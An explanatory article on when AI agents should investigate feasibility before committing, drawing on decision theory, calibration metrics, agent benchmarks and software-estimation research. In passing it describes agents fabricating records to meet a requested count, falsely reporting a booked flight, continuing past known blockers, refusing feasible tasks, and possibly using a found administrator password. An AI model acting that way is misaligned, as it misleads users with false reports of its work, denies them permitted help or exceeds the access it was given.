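# When an AI agent should investigate feasibility before committing to a plan

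## Three responses to a task of unknown difficulty

An AI agent is software in which a language model pursues a goal by using tools. It reads files, runs commands, searches the web or books a flight, and chooses each step based on the last result. People give agents tasks without knowing how hard they are, and occasionally ask for something impossible. The agent seldom knows at first either. It can start work immediately, investigate first, or tell the person who asked about its doubts. Businesses face the same choice with large projects, and often pay for a feasibility study before spending money on anything else. An agent also faces it with small tasks, where a formal study would take more effort than the task itself.

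*Agentic Self-Awareness* (Chen, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026), a study from the software company Salesforce, gives the example of a request to recover eleven records when only five ever existed. Suppose the records were in a damaged file. An agent that starts at once writes a recovery script and gets five records back. This looks like fair progress, so the agent tries a second method and a third, and it may end up inventing six records to reach eleven. An agent that investigates first looks for a quick way to check the count, such as a log of past insertions, and learns that there were only five before it changes anything. An agent that reports tells the user that the file held five records, offers to recover those, and asks where the figure of eleven came from. It could also report its doubt without checking, but that would be a guess, and if a similar file did hold eleven records, the same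 guess would leave recoverable data unrecovered.

Reading the log is a probe, a limited, low-effort action that an agent takes to learn whether or how it can do a task. Commitment means acting on a plan in a way that uses up resources or is hard to undo, as when the script overwrites the damaged file. Deferral means stopping and telling the user about the blocker, the specific fact that makes the task infeasible. Here, the blocker is that six of the records never existed. The value of information is the expected gain from learning something before deciding, compared with deciding now. Decision theorists have a way to calculate it.

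*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of test tasks on when agents should hold back, separates probes from commitments by the type of tool used. Of the 541 tools in its simulated environments, 246 only look things up, 119 only check whether a condition holds, and 176 change something. The distinction is less sharp in practice because reading also takes time and money, so a six-hour probe is itself a kind of commitment.

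An agent consists of a model and a harness, the software around the model that supplies its prompts, tools, control flow and stopping rules. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating both together. The harness can determine whether the agent starts work or investigates first, before the model makes any decision. For example, it can require a feasibility estimate before the first action, or provide no tools for investigating.

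A trace is the recorded sequence of an agent's reasoning, actions and results on one task. Anthropic distinguishes it from the outcome, the state of the environment at the end. For example, an agent may end by saying it has booked a flight when the airline's database has no reservation. For the eleven records, the outcome might be a file with eleven rows, and a reader would need the trace to learn that the agent had found five and made up the rest.

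### Feasibility, capability and permission

A task is feasible if its requirements and the available environment allow a legitimate completion, regardless of which agent attempts it. Capability is whether a particular agent would succeed at a feasible task. For example, no agent can recover records that never existed, but a weak agent may also fail to recover records that did exist.

The two kinds of failure look alike from outside, and developers also confuse them. Anthropic advises that when a leading model fails a test task on every one of many attempts, the task is most likely broken. One test, for example, asked for a script without saying where to save it, but the model could pass only if it saved the script in one particular place. The company's Claude Opus 4.5 model at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published computational results. A researcher then found unclear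 instructions, a grader that rejected 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991…, and tasks with random results that nobody could reproduce exactly. After the faults were fixed, the model scored 95% with a less restrictive harness.

Lack of permission can also make a task infeasible. Suppose the six missing records do exist on a backup server, and the agent finds an administrator's password in a configuration file. Recovery is now technically possible and the agent is capable of it, but the user never authorised that route. Because feasibility requires a legitimate way to complete the task, the task remains infeasible while the password is the only way in. Unlike the original blocker, this one might be removed if the user gives permission, which is a good reason to ask. A more capable agent probably needs this rule more, since it will find more unauthorised routes.

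People sometimes disagree about whether a solution is legitimate. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test in which Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The grader marked the attempt as a failure, although Anthropic thought the solution was better for the user.

### Three kinds of blocked task

Chen and colleagues sort blocked tasks by what is wrong with them and when the evidence appears. In the simplest kind, a prerequisite is missing from the outset. For example, a shopper asks to exchange an item that is not in the order they name. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a user asks for a payment, but the agent has no payment tool. The agent can discover this kind of problem from the request, the list of tools or the initial state of the environment before it commits to anything. In the payment example, stopping early used less than a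 tenth of the resources that carrying on to failure did.

Other tasks have conflicting or incomplete requirements. For example, a shopper insists on changing an item in an order and keeping the order cancellable, but the shop's system does not allow both. Further searching will not help because the problem is in the request, and someone has to decide which requirement to drop. In such cases, the agent often defers by asking a question. Liu and colleagues accept a request for clarification as a proper way to defer, but not halting without explanation or voicing misgivings while carrying out the action anyway.

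Sometimes an agent can discover a blocker only during execution. For example, the order number is valid and the customer has an account, but when the agent reads both records it finds that the order belongs to somebody else. The agent couldn't have known this from the request, so it was right to start, but it should stop once it finds the mismatch. Chen and colleagues therefore assess the agent's decision when decisive evidence first becomes available, which may be after several tool calls.

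The order of steps matters when a blocker can appear late in a task. Liu and colleagues describe a traveller who asks an agent to cancel an outbound flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. Leading models cancelled the flight before discovering that no suitable seat existed, then accurately reported the problem when it was too late to help. If the agent had checked for seats first, it would have found the same problem while the traveller still had the original booking. Starting such a task is therefore safe only if the agent can undo the early steps.

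### Two errors, and scores that miss one of them

A task falls into one of four cases, depending on what the agent believes about it and what is true of it. "Belief" here means only the estimate the agent states or acts on.

| | Task is feasible | Task is infeasible |
|---|---|---|
| Agent believes it feasible | Proceeds, correctly | False continuation |
| Agent believes it infeasible | False abstention | Defers, correctly |

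False continuation is carrying on with an infeasible task, and false abstention is declining or abandoning a feasible one. An agent that attempts a feasible task and fails has made neither error, because it made the right decision but lacked the capability. The table relies on the assumption that agents act on their beliefs, which they do not always do. An agent that notes in its trace what makes the task infeasible but continues anyway has still made a false continuation.

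An agent may correctly foresee that it will fail at a task that a better agent or a person could complete. If it declines, this counts as a false abstention (lower left in the table), but the user may still be well served, provided the agent says that it cannot do the task and does not claim that nobody can.

Most tests of agents count completed tasks. An infeasible task cannot be legitimately completed, so an agent scores zero whether it reads the log, finds five records and explains the problem, or tries recovery methods for an hour and gives up. An agent that invents six records gets full marks if the grader only counts rows. If a test contains no infeasible tasks, false continuation cannot occur and stopping can only lose points. Cheng and colleagues observe that existing tests mainly reward persistence for this reason.

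Conversely, if a test scores only correct abstention on blocked tasks, an agent that refuses every request gets a perfect score, and a developer who tunes an agent towards that score has no reason to notice that it refuses everything. Anthropic met the general problem when it built tests for web search in its chat product. A test that covers only questions on which a model should search can produce a model that searches for almost everything.

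Liu and colleagues' test addresses this by pairing each task the agent should carry out with a near-copy, altered in one detail, that it should not. The agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. An agent that ignores the content and acts at random with probability *p* gets a pair right with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 25%.

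Even a paired test does not show which error a user will meet more often, because that depends on how common infeasible tasks are. If 40 of 1,000 tasks are infeasible, an agent that wrongly continues on half of those and wrongly declines 5% of the rest makes 20 false continuations and 48 false abstentions, even though its rate for the first error is ten times its rate for the second. Chen and colleagues note that their tasks do not estimate how often blockers arise in real use. The errors also differ in how much they harm the user. After a false abstention the user may have to send one more message, while a false continuation may leave them without a flight.

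### Calibration and discrimination

An agent that could estimate its chances of success well would know when to start and when to investigate feasibility first. Such estimates can be good in two ways. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities of success match actual success rates. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard illustration, in which about 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct. Discrimination is how well the estimates separate tasks the agent will complete from those it will fail.

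Suppose three agents attempt the same ten tasks. Each completes tasks 1 to 5 and fails tasks 6 to 10, and each has stated its probability of success beforehand.

| Tasks | Result | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | completed | 50% | 95% | 80% |
| 5 | completed | 50% | 95% | 20% |
| 6 | failed | 50% | 85% | 80% |
| 7–10 | failed | 50% | 85% | 20% |
| Expected calibration error | | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
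| AUROC | | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration, and lower is better. One sorts the predictions into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the actual success rate, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |success rate in bin b − average stated probability in bin b|

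Agent B estimated a 95% chance of success on five tasks and completed all of them, a gap of 0.05 between its estimate and its success rate. It estimated 85% on the other five and completed none, a gap of 0.85. The average gap is 0.45. Agent A has no gap, since it estimated 50% for every task and completed half of them.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly drawn success had a higher stated probability than a randomly drawn failure. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with ties counting as half, so a score of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip. The ten tasks allow 25 pairs of one success and one failure. Agent B wins all 25, for an AUROC of 1, and Agent A ties all 25, for 0.5. Agent C wins 16, ties 8 and loses 1, which makes 20 out of 25, or 0.8.

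Agent A is therefore perfectly calibrated but cannot tell one task from another, while Agent B ranks the tasks perfectly but is badly overconfident. Only the order of the estimates affects AUROC, so a model could inflate all its confidences by the same amount and keep the same score, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes. ECE can favor the less useful of two estimators. *The ACUTE Protocol* (2026) gives the example of an estimator that assigns 0.75 to every correct answer and 0.25 to every wrong one. It has a higher calibration error than one that always gives the average success rate, although only the first helps in making a decision.

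All three agents now follow the same rule: start a task if the stated chance of success is at least 60%, and otherwise investigate. Agent A investigates everything. Agent B starts everything, including the five tasks it will fail. Agent C starts five tasks and completes four. Someone who has seen Agent B's record can raise its threshold to 90%, and Agent B then makes no mistakes on these tasks. No threshold helps Agent A. To improve its estimates, it needs information that differs from task to task, which a probe is meant to provide.

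Both halves of the example occur in practice. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex model estimate whether finished code changes were correct. A standard statistical rescaling cut the estimates' calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01, making them accurate on average. But their AUROC was 0.58, and this kind of rescaling does not change their order, so they remained nearly useless for picking out the failures.

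*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) gives a medical example of the reverse. Two models of heart-disease risk distinguished higher-risk from lower-risk patients almost equally well, with scores of 0.771 and 0.776, but the second overestimated risk. At the usual treatment threshold of 20%, the first model would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and the second would select 206.

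What an agent estimates matters as much as how accurate the estimate is. Kaddour and colleagues asked about success, which depends on both feasibility and capability. Chen and colleagues asked agents only whether the task allowed a warranted completion. On one set of command-line tasks, the answers distinguished well between tasks that did and tasks that didn't (AUROC 0.890), with a calibration error of 0.192. An agent might reasonably give a hard programming task a 99% chance of being feasible and itself a 30% chance of succeeding. If it reported only the 30%, the user could not tell whether to change the request or find a better agent.

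## Theory: what a check before starting is worth

An agent with a good estimate of its chances still has to decide whether to act on the estimate or learn more first. In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out a way to calculate which is better. In *Information Value Theory* (1966), Ronald Howard applied the idea to a construction company bidding for a contract, and calculated the most it should pay to learn its rivals' lowest bid before bidding.

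The calculation compares choosing now with learning something and then choosing. Let U(a, s) be the payoff from action *a* when the world is in state *s*. For an agent with a task, the actions might be starting and reporting, and the states "feasible" and "infeasible". Perfect information reveals the state exactly:

Value of perfect information = E_s[max_a U(a, s)] − max_a E_s[U(a, s)]

Here E_s is an average over the states, weighted by their probabilities, and max_a means choosing the best action. In the first term the agent learns the state and then picks the best action for it, while in the second it has to pick one action for all states.

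Most probes give imperfect information, a result *r* that only makes some states more likely than before:

Value of imperfect information = E_r[max_a E(U(a, s) | r)] − max_a E_s[U(a, s)]

A probe's value is the average expected payoff if the agent picks the best action after each possible result, weighted by how likely that result is, minus the best expected payoff without the probe. The probe is worth making if this value exceeds that of the time and other resources it uses. No probe can be worth more than perfect information, so an agent can reject a probe that would use more resources than perfect information is worth, without working out how accurate the probe is.

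Both formulas assume that the decision-maker cares only about the average payoff. For someone who dislikes risk, Raiffa and Schlaifer measured the increase in expected utility, while Howard measured the highest price the person should pay for the information. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* advises against using the utility measure to compare different decisions when attitudes to risk matter. The examples below use average payoffs, for which the two measures agree.

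### Why free information cannot hurt an ideal agent

Information has value only if some result would change what the agent does. If an agent would try to recover eleven records whatever the log contained, reading the log has no value for that decision. The two terms of the formula are then equal because the agent picks the same action after every result.

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected value of an ideal agent's decision. An agent that decides without reading the log must choose one action to cover everything the log might contain. An agent that reads it first can choose the best action for each result, and one of its options is always to do what it would have done anyway. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, shows that the proof comes down to the order of two operations:

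Σ_r max_a w(r, a) ≥ max_a Σ_r w(r, a)

Here w(r, a) is the expected payoff of action *a* after result *r*, multiplied by the probability of *r*. Choosing the best action for each result and adding up the values of w gives a total at least as large as any single action can give. The two sides are equal only when a single action is best after every result. Skyrms also reports that Frank Ramsey sketched a version of the theorem in two manuscript pages in the 1920s.

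Ahmed and Salow point out in *Don't Look Now* that a free check must take no time and forgo no opportunities, as well as cost no money. It must also leave the situation as it was. Skyrms illustrates this with a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment, but uses it up by lighting it to check that it is dry. An agent makes the same mistake if it tests a recovery script on the only copy of a damaged file.

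Good's proof also requires the agent to be certain that it will use the result properly. Skyrms gives the example of a compulsive loser who draws the right conclusion from an experiment and then deliberately picks the worst action. An agent has a similar fault if it reads the log, notes that only five records existed and keeps looking for eleven. A probe uses resources without helping such an agent, so a developer would do better to fix how the agent uses results than to add more probes.

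Ahmed and Salow give a stranger counterexample. An unmarked clock has one hand, which can be in any of 60 positions, and a glance locates it only to within one position. A person can bet that the position is odd or that it is even, and each bet costs 60 cents and pays a dollar. Without looking, each bet has a 50% chance of winning, so neither is worth buying. If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 as possibilities. Two of these are even, so the person bets on even and loses. Looking leads to the losing bet at every position, so a person who knows this in advance should refuse to look.

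Ahmed and Salow acknowledge that the example depends on a disputed account of what one learns from a glance. Even without that account, their replacement for "look before you leap" is useful advice, which is to make your action depend on the answer to a question. For the missing records, the question is whether the file ever held eleven. Before opening the log, the agent can decide to start recovery if the answer is yes and to report if the answer is no. If it would do the same thing either way, it doesn't need to open the log.

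### A worked example

Suppose a finished task is worth 100 to the user. Subtracting 40 for the attempt leaves a gain of 60. A failed attempt loses 60, which is 40 for the attempt and 20 for the user's work repairing what the agent changed. Reporting at once instead of attempting the task is worth 0. The chance that the task is feasible is 0.6, and we assume for now that the agent succeeds at every feasible task.

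Starting immediately is worth 0.6 × 60 − 0.4 × 60 = 12. This is better than reporting, so without further information the agent should start. With perfect information, it would start only the feasible tasks and report the rest, which is worth 0.6 × 60 = 36, or 24 more than starting immediately.

The agent has a probe that costs 5. It flags 80% of infeasible tasks and 10% of feasible ones.

| Probe result | Chance that this result occurs and the task is feasible | Chance that this result occurs and the task is infeasible | Contribution to expected value if the agent starts | Better action |
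|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| No flag | 0.54 | 0.08 | 27.6 | Start |
| Flag | 0.06 | 0.32 | −15.6 | Report |

If the agent starts only unflagged tasks, its expected value is 27.6, which is 15.6 more than if it starts every task. Subtracting 5 for the probe leaves 22.6, still 10.6 more than starting every task. The whole gain comes from skipping the flagged tasks, which lose value on average.

Now suppose the agent believes the task has a 0.9 chance of being feasible. A flag would lower its estimate only to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.08), or about 0.53. Since gains and losses are both 60, starting is worthwhile at any chance above 0.5. The agent would therefore start whatever the probe showed, so it values the probe at zero. If the true chance is still 0.6, skipping the probe loses its user 10.6 per task on average. The kind of overconfidence that Kaddour and colleagues measured in coding agents thus leads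 an agent into infeasible tasks and also removes its reason to check them.

An overly pessimistic agent also sees no reason to probe. If it puts the chance at 0.1, a clean result would raise its estimate only to 0.33, and it would report anyway. It therefore abandons feasible tasks without looking at them. Under these assumptions, an agent should report if its estimate is below about 0.26, start if it is above about 0.80, and probe in between. The estimate can be quite rough. An agent that believes 0.4 when the truth is 0.7 still makes the right choice, because both values call for a probe.

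The loss from a failed attempt matters as much as the probability that the plan is feasible. Suppose a failed attempt loses only 10, because the agent discovers the problem early and can undo its work. Starting is now worth 0.6 × 60 − 0.4 × 10 = 32, and perfect information would add only 4. A probe that lowers the payoff by 5 is therefore not worth making, however accurate it is, and the agent should start without it. Even if this probe flagged the plan, the agent should start, because the plan would still have a 16% chance of being feasible, and an attempt that gains 60 or loses 10 is worth making at anything above 14%.

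The agent's capability also changes the figures. Suppose a failure still loses 60, but the agent succeeds at only 80% of feasible tasks. Starting unchecked now loses 2.4 on average. Probing first gains a net 9.6, even though the probe detects only infeasibility and the agent will still fail at some tasks that pass. An agent that assumed it would succeed at every feasible task would overestimate the value of a pass.

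### An attempt can be a probe

An attempt that loses only 10 when it fails reveals whether the task is feasible, as a probe does. A separate probe reduces the payoff by the same amount whatever it finds, while an attempt loses the 10 only if it fails, and if it succeeds, the work is done.

At the original prices, the agent could instead work on a copy of the file, spend the first 10 of the 40 that the task requires, and stop if it has met an apparent blocker. If this first stage is as accurate as the earlier probe, the agent stops on 80% of infeasible tasks and 10% of feasible ones, or 38% of all tasks. The stage costs twice as much as the probe, but the agent wastes the money only when it stops. The expected value is 27.6 − 0.38 × 10 = 23.8, slightly more than the 22.6 from probing first.

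This works only if the attempt is bounded and can be undone. If the agent ignores the blocker and continues to the end, the value falls back to 12. If it works on the original file and stopping early leaves the user with the same repair loss of 20, the value is 16.2, and the separate probe is again the better choice.

*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) includes both kinds of investigation in a task where the agent has to read a data file without knowing its format. The agent can use a test that reveals one feature of the format, such as which character separates the columns, or it can guess the format and run its code. A failed run does not end the task, and its output may help the agent correct the guess. Each test and each run reduces the final reward. Trying the most likely format first can be a sensible way to investigate if a run reduces the reward much less than a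 test does, but it is better to test first if a run reduces it much more.

### Choosing what to check, and when to stop

Agents usually have several things they could check or try. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) studies the general problem, which it calls Pandora's problem. A searcher faces closed boxes with unknown rewards. Opening a box costs money and may take time. The searcher can stop at any time, but keeps only the best reward found so far, or a fallback if nothing better has turned up.

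Weitzman proved that the searcher can find the best of the many possible strategies using one number for each box, its reservation price. This is the sure reward that would leave her indifferent between taking it and opening the box. She should always open the box with the highest reservation price next, and stop once the best reward she has found exceeds the reservation price of every closed box.

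For a box that holds reward R with probability *p* and nothing otherwise, and costs *c* to open without delay, the indifference point *z* satisfies

z = −c + pR + (1 − p)z, which gives z = R − c/p.

When all the boxes offer the same reward, the searcher should therefore open them in descending order of probability of success per unit of cost. Suppose an agent can try to recover a file by two independent methods, one that works 60% of the time and costs 20, and one that works 20% of the time and costs 5. It should try the less reliable method first, because the expected cost is then 5 + 0.8 × 20 = 21, compared with 20 + 0.4 × 5 = 22 in the reverse order.

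Trying a risky project first can be the better choice even when it is worth less on its own. In Weitzman's example, a firm has two possible research projects and will use only one. The safe project is cheaper and faster, and is worth 55.5 by itself, compared with 19.7 for the risky one. But starting with the risky project is worth 56.3 overall, versus 55.9 for starting with the safe one. If the risky project is a big success, the firm can stop there and save the cost of the safe one, which it can still try if the risky project fails.

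Weitzman assumed that the boxes are independent, but that assumption often fails when the doubt is about feasibility. If an agent is trying to recover missing records that never existed, every method will fail for the same reason. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the records exist, and that each method works half the time if they do. Each try costs 20 and success is worth 100. The first try has a 30% chance of success, so it is worth making. After one failure, the next method has a 21% chance and is still barely worth trying. After two failures, the chance is 14% and the agent should stop. An agent that treats each method as a fresh 30% chance will continue until it runs out of methods.

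Weitzman warned that the best strategy could be very complicated when rewards are related, though he thought it plausible that a searcher should favour boxes that also give information about the others. The log of past insertions is such a box because it gives information about every recovery method, although reading it recovers nothing.

His searcher also has to open a box before taking what is inside, whereas an agent can start a task unchecked. *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2017) drops that requirement. With a single box, the best choice then depends on how the value of the outside option compares with two cutoffs. The agent should take the box unopened if the outside option is worth less than the lower cutoff, which Doval calls the backup value. It should take the outside option if that is worth more than the upper cutoff, Weitzman's reservation price. If the value falls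 between the two, the agent should inspect the box.

These choices correspond to starting, reporting and investigating. If a perfect probe reduced the payoff by 5 in the worked example, the cutoffs would be −47.5 and about 51.7. Reporting is worth 0, which lies between them, so the agent should probe. It should start without probing only if reporting would leave the user worse off by more than 47.5, perhaps because a deadline would pass while the agent waited for a reply. If a failed attempt loses only 10, the lower cutoff rises to 2.5. Reporting is then below the cutoff, so starting without probing is the best choice, as before.

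When there are several boxes and any of them can be taken unopened, no simple ranking-based policy is optimal, as Beyhaghi and Kleinberg (2019) note in *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection*. They turn instead to policies that come close to the best one. Doval gives the example of a student choosing between schools, who can visit each one at a small cost or enrol without visiting. The order in which the student should visit two of them can depend on what a visit to a third reveals. An agent that can choose whether to check something should likewise not expect a fixed checklist to be optimal.

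### A rule for repeated checks

Ding and colleagues adapt the problem for language-model agents. Exactly one of several boxes contains a prize worth 1, and the agent knows each box's probability of containing it. At every step, the agent can check a box or commit to one. Each check multiplies the eventual reward by a number *g* between 0 and 1, so with *g* = 0.7, a correct choice after two checks earns 0.49. Committing ends the game, and a wrong choice earns nothing. A programmer faces a similar choice between running a test to locate a bug and changing the code on a guess.

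The rule for committing follows from comparing the two actions. Let *p* be the probability of the likeliest box. Committing to it is worth *p*. If the agent checks it instead, there is a probability *p* that the prize is there, and the agent then commits and collects it. Otherwise it goes on with the remaining boxes, and V is the value of doing so in the best way. The check shrinks both outcomes by *g*, so the agent should commit when

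p > g[p + (1 − p)V].

Moving the terms in *p* to one side gives a threshold for the probability:

p > gV / (1 − g + gV).

With two boxes, a negative check shows that the prize is in the other one, so V is 1 and the threshold is *g*. With more boxes, a negative check usually leaves the agent unsure, so V is below 1 and the threshold is lower than *g*.

Take one box with probability 0.5, five with probability 0.1 each, and g = 0.7. To find V, one works backwards from the end. Suppose the first check finds nothing, which leaves five equally likely boxes:

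| Equally likely boxes left | Value of committing now | Value of checking one |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.700 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.560 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.469 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.403 |

So V is 0.403. Checking the most likely box at the start is worth 0.7 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.403), or about 0.49. Committing to that box is worth 0.50, so the agent should commit, even though 0.5 is well below 0.7.

In their main text, Ding and colleagues give a simpler rule, which is to commit when a box's probability exceeds *g* and otherwise check the most likely one. Their appendix has the full calculation, working backwards as above, and they scored their agents against that version. The simple rule never makes an agent commit too early, because checking is never worth more than *g*, but it can make an agent check when it should commit. It does so in this example, where the loss is under 0.01. The loss is larger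 with one box at 0.69 and ten at 0.031, where committing is worth 0.69 and checking only about 0.53.

In the game, one of the boxes always holds the prize, so the task is always feasible. A wrong commitment earns zero, the same as giving up, so an agent loses nothing by guessing and never has a reason to report. The discount accounts for delay well enough, but a developer who wanted an agent to defer on a doubtful task would have to add the chance that every box is empty and a penalty for damage.

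### Irreversible choices

An agent that makes a choice it cannot undo also gives up the chance to use information that arrives later. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed this in 1974 for the development of natural land. A developer can build next year on land left alone this year, but cannot easily restore a valley after flooding it. Option value is the extra value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

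In the worked example, suppose the user will know tomorrow whether the task is feasible. Waiting until then and starting only if it is feasible is worth 36, while starting today is worth 12 and reporting and dropping the task is worth 0. The option value of waiting is therefore 24, the same as the value of perfect information, because only an agent that has not yet started can use the answer. The agent should start today only if a day's delay reduces the value to the user by more than 24. If a failed attempt lost only 10, that threshold would fall to 4.

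Reporting a doubt usually keeps the choice open, since the user can still tell the agent to go ahead. Starting the task may remove that choice, as it did for the traveller with the cancelled flight.

Sometimes every useful step carries risk. Weitzman considers a mining machine that may break down after any dig, ending all further mining. The owner should dig next where there is the most gold per unit of breakdown risk. Similarly, an agent should take a step that gains 10 with a 1% chance of ruining the rest of the job before one that gains 50 with a 10% chance. A probe can be risky too. Weitzman notes that the discount on a box can represent the chance that investigating it causes a catastrophic accident and ends the search.

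### The cost of deciding whether to investigate

Skyrms extends Good's theorem to cases where an agent learns only by thinking, without opening a file or running a test. Thinking cannot lower the expected value of a decision if it uses no resources and the agent regards it as a way of learning. The second condition requires the agent's present probability to equal the average of the probabilities it expects to end up with. An agent fails this condition if it expects to convince itself to take on a task regardless of the facts.

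But thinking takes time and computing power. In their 1991 work on metareasoning, or reasoning about reasoning, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated each computation as an action and weighed the resources it uses against the expected improvement in the agent's choice of what to do. Estimating that improvement also takes computation, so an agent that tried to justify every step of thought in advance would have to justify each estimate too, and would never begin.

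Good's theorem implies a limit on how much effort an agent should put into deciding whether to investigate. In the worked example, suppose the agent always makes the probe without first calculating whether it is worthwhile. Because the agent can ignore an unhelpful result, this policy does worse than the best one by at most the cost of the probe, which is 5, on average. The agent should therefore never spend more than 5 on deciding whether to probe. If the check is as small as reading a log, the agent should do it without deliberating, but a six-hour investigation deserves some thought beforehand.

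Developers can calculate the cutoffs once and build them into the harness, because 0.26 and 0.80 apply to any task with the same payoffs and the same probe. The agent then only has to judge roughly where a task falls relative to them. The cutoffs stop being correct when the payoffs change, for example when the agent moves from a test database to a live one.

### Unknown odds, unforeseen blockers and harm to others

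The worked example began with a 0.6 chance of feasibility, but a real agent has to estimate that figure from similar tasks or learn it along the way. Adam (1999), in *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative*, found that reservation prices still give the best strategy for a large class of learning rules, so a searcher who is still learning about the boxes does not always need a new theory. Good's guarantee does not cover an agent that cannot settle on probabilities at all. Eichberger and Pasichnichenko (2025) show that information can have negative value for such an agent, depending on its attitude to ambiguity.

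Unforeseen blockers are harder to handle because the formulas require a list of what might be true. A graduate student in operations research, commenting on the LessWrong post *Value of Information*, observed that decision analysis tends to assume a "small world", in which the model is complete and unbiased. The student added that listing career options is probably harder than choosing among them. An agent has the same trouble listing blockers. It can look for a missing file or an expired password if it thinks of them, but its check may miss a problem that nobody has imagined.

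In the worked example, suppose the probe catches only 40% of infeasible tasks, because half of those it was supposed to catch have blockers of an unexpected kind. Its net value drops from 10.6 to 1. The agent also becomes overconfident after a clean result, which it takes to mean an 87% chance of feasibility when the true figure is 69%. Even after a probe finds nothing, the agent has good reason to work in stages that can be undone, since an attempt can run into blockers nobody expected. Much of an agent's work resembles research that a firm pays for as it goes and can abandon when prospects worsen. Weitzman left such cases out and thought them very hard to model well.

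The calculation also counts only the losses that someone includes. Suppose that when an attempt fails, the user loses 60 and other people lose 100, perhaps because the agent locks them out of a shared database. Starting unchecked is still worth 12 to the user, but −28 to everyone together. Probing first is worth 14.6 to everyone together, after subtracting 5 for the probe. If the only available probe meant subtracting 20 instead, the user would gain most if the agent started unchecked, but reporting would be best for everyone together.

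The investigation can also harm other people. If probing a live system has a 1-in-90 chance of causing an accident with a loss of 1,000, the expected harm is about 11, enough to cancel the whole net gain of 10.6. Estimates of such small probabilities are seldom accurate enough to settle whether to probe. Even a positive total does not give the agent permission to impose a loss on someone who never agreed to it. In the backup server case, trying the administrator's password would be an easy and accurate way to find out whether the six records exist, but the agent should still ask first.

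## Evidence from software projects run by people

An agent deciding whether a probe is worthwhile needs to know roughly how likely the task is to work and how much time and money an attempt will take. Managers of software projects have had to judge both for decades, and researchers have compared their estimates with what happened. Most of the records concern cost and time, because organisations rarely keep final figures for projects they abandon. The records are therefore better evidence of how far people misjudge the size of feasible work than of how often they take on work that cannot be done.

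### The cone of uncertainty

Barry Boehm, an engineer at the aerospace company TRW, drew a diagram in his 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics* of how wrong an estimate can be at each stage of a project. The range is wide at the start and narrows to a point at the end. Steve McConnell, who runs a software training company, popularised the diagram in the 1990s as the cone of uncertainty. McConnell (2010), in *Software Development's Cone of Uncertainty*, gives these ranges:

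| Stage completed | What the team has settled | Range of error | A project estimated at 12 months could take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial concept | Little beyond the idea | 0.25 to 4 times | 3 to 48 months |
| Product definition | What the product is for and what it will leave out | 0.5 to 2 times | 6 to 24 months |
| Requirements | What exactly it must do | 0.67 to 1.5 times | 8 to 18 months |
| User interface design | How people will operate it | 0.8 to 1.25 times | about 10 to 15 months |

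The range shrinks further during detailed design and disappears when the software is finished. Most of the narrowing happens in the first 20–30% of the calendar time, and McConnell advises organisations not to make firm commitments until then.

He also warns that an estimator cannot narrow the range by spending another week on the estimate, because the uncertainty is in the project itself. For example, an estimator can't give a single figure for a product's cost until someone decides whether it needs a Spanish version. An agent that keeps thinking about a vague request without opening a file or asking a question has much the same problem.

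Boehm originally set these ranges, including the widely copied factors of four and two, by judgment rather than measurement. Laurent Bossavit, in *The Cone of Uncertainty*, traced the diagram to the 1981 book and found a footnote in which Boehm explained that the ranges were subjective limits that should hold 80% of the time. A 1990 paper by Luiz Laranjeira described them as empirically validated, and McConnell then cited that paper as research. Boehm and colleagues later tested the model on data from U.S. Air Force projects and other sources. Bossavit also finds the ranges' symmetry odd, since software projects run late much more often than they finish early.

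Project data raised a more serious objection to the cone. *Schedule estimation and uncertainty surrounding the cone of uncertainty* (Little, 2006) compared managers' estimates with actual durations at Landmark Graphics, a company that makes software for the oil industry. On average, projects took about twice as long as managers had first estimated, and the range of error was nearly the same throughout a project. In 2010, Laurenz Eveleens and Chris Verhoef analysed 5,457 forecasts from 1,211 projects and found that estimates leaned consistently low in some organisations and high in others, depending on what people used them for. A cone centred on the right answer doesn't describe the estimates of managers who report the earliest possible date or pad the budget.

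Estimates of a project's total length also narrow partly because the time already spent is known. Suppose a team is 80 days into a project and estimates that 20 days of work remain, with a range of 10 to 40. Its estimate for the whole project is 90 to 120 days, which looks precise, but the estimate for the remaining work still spans a factor of four. An agent deciding whether to continue should look at the remaining work, because no decision can recover the first 80 days.

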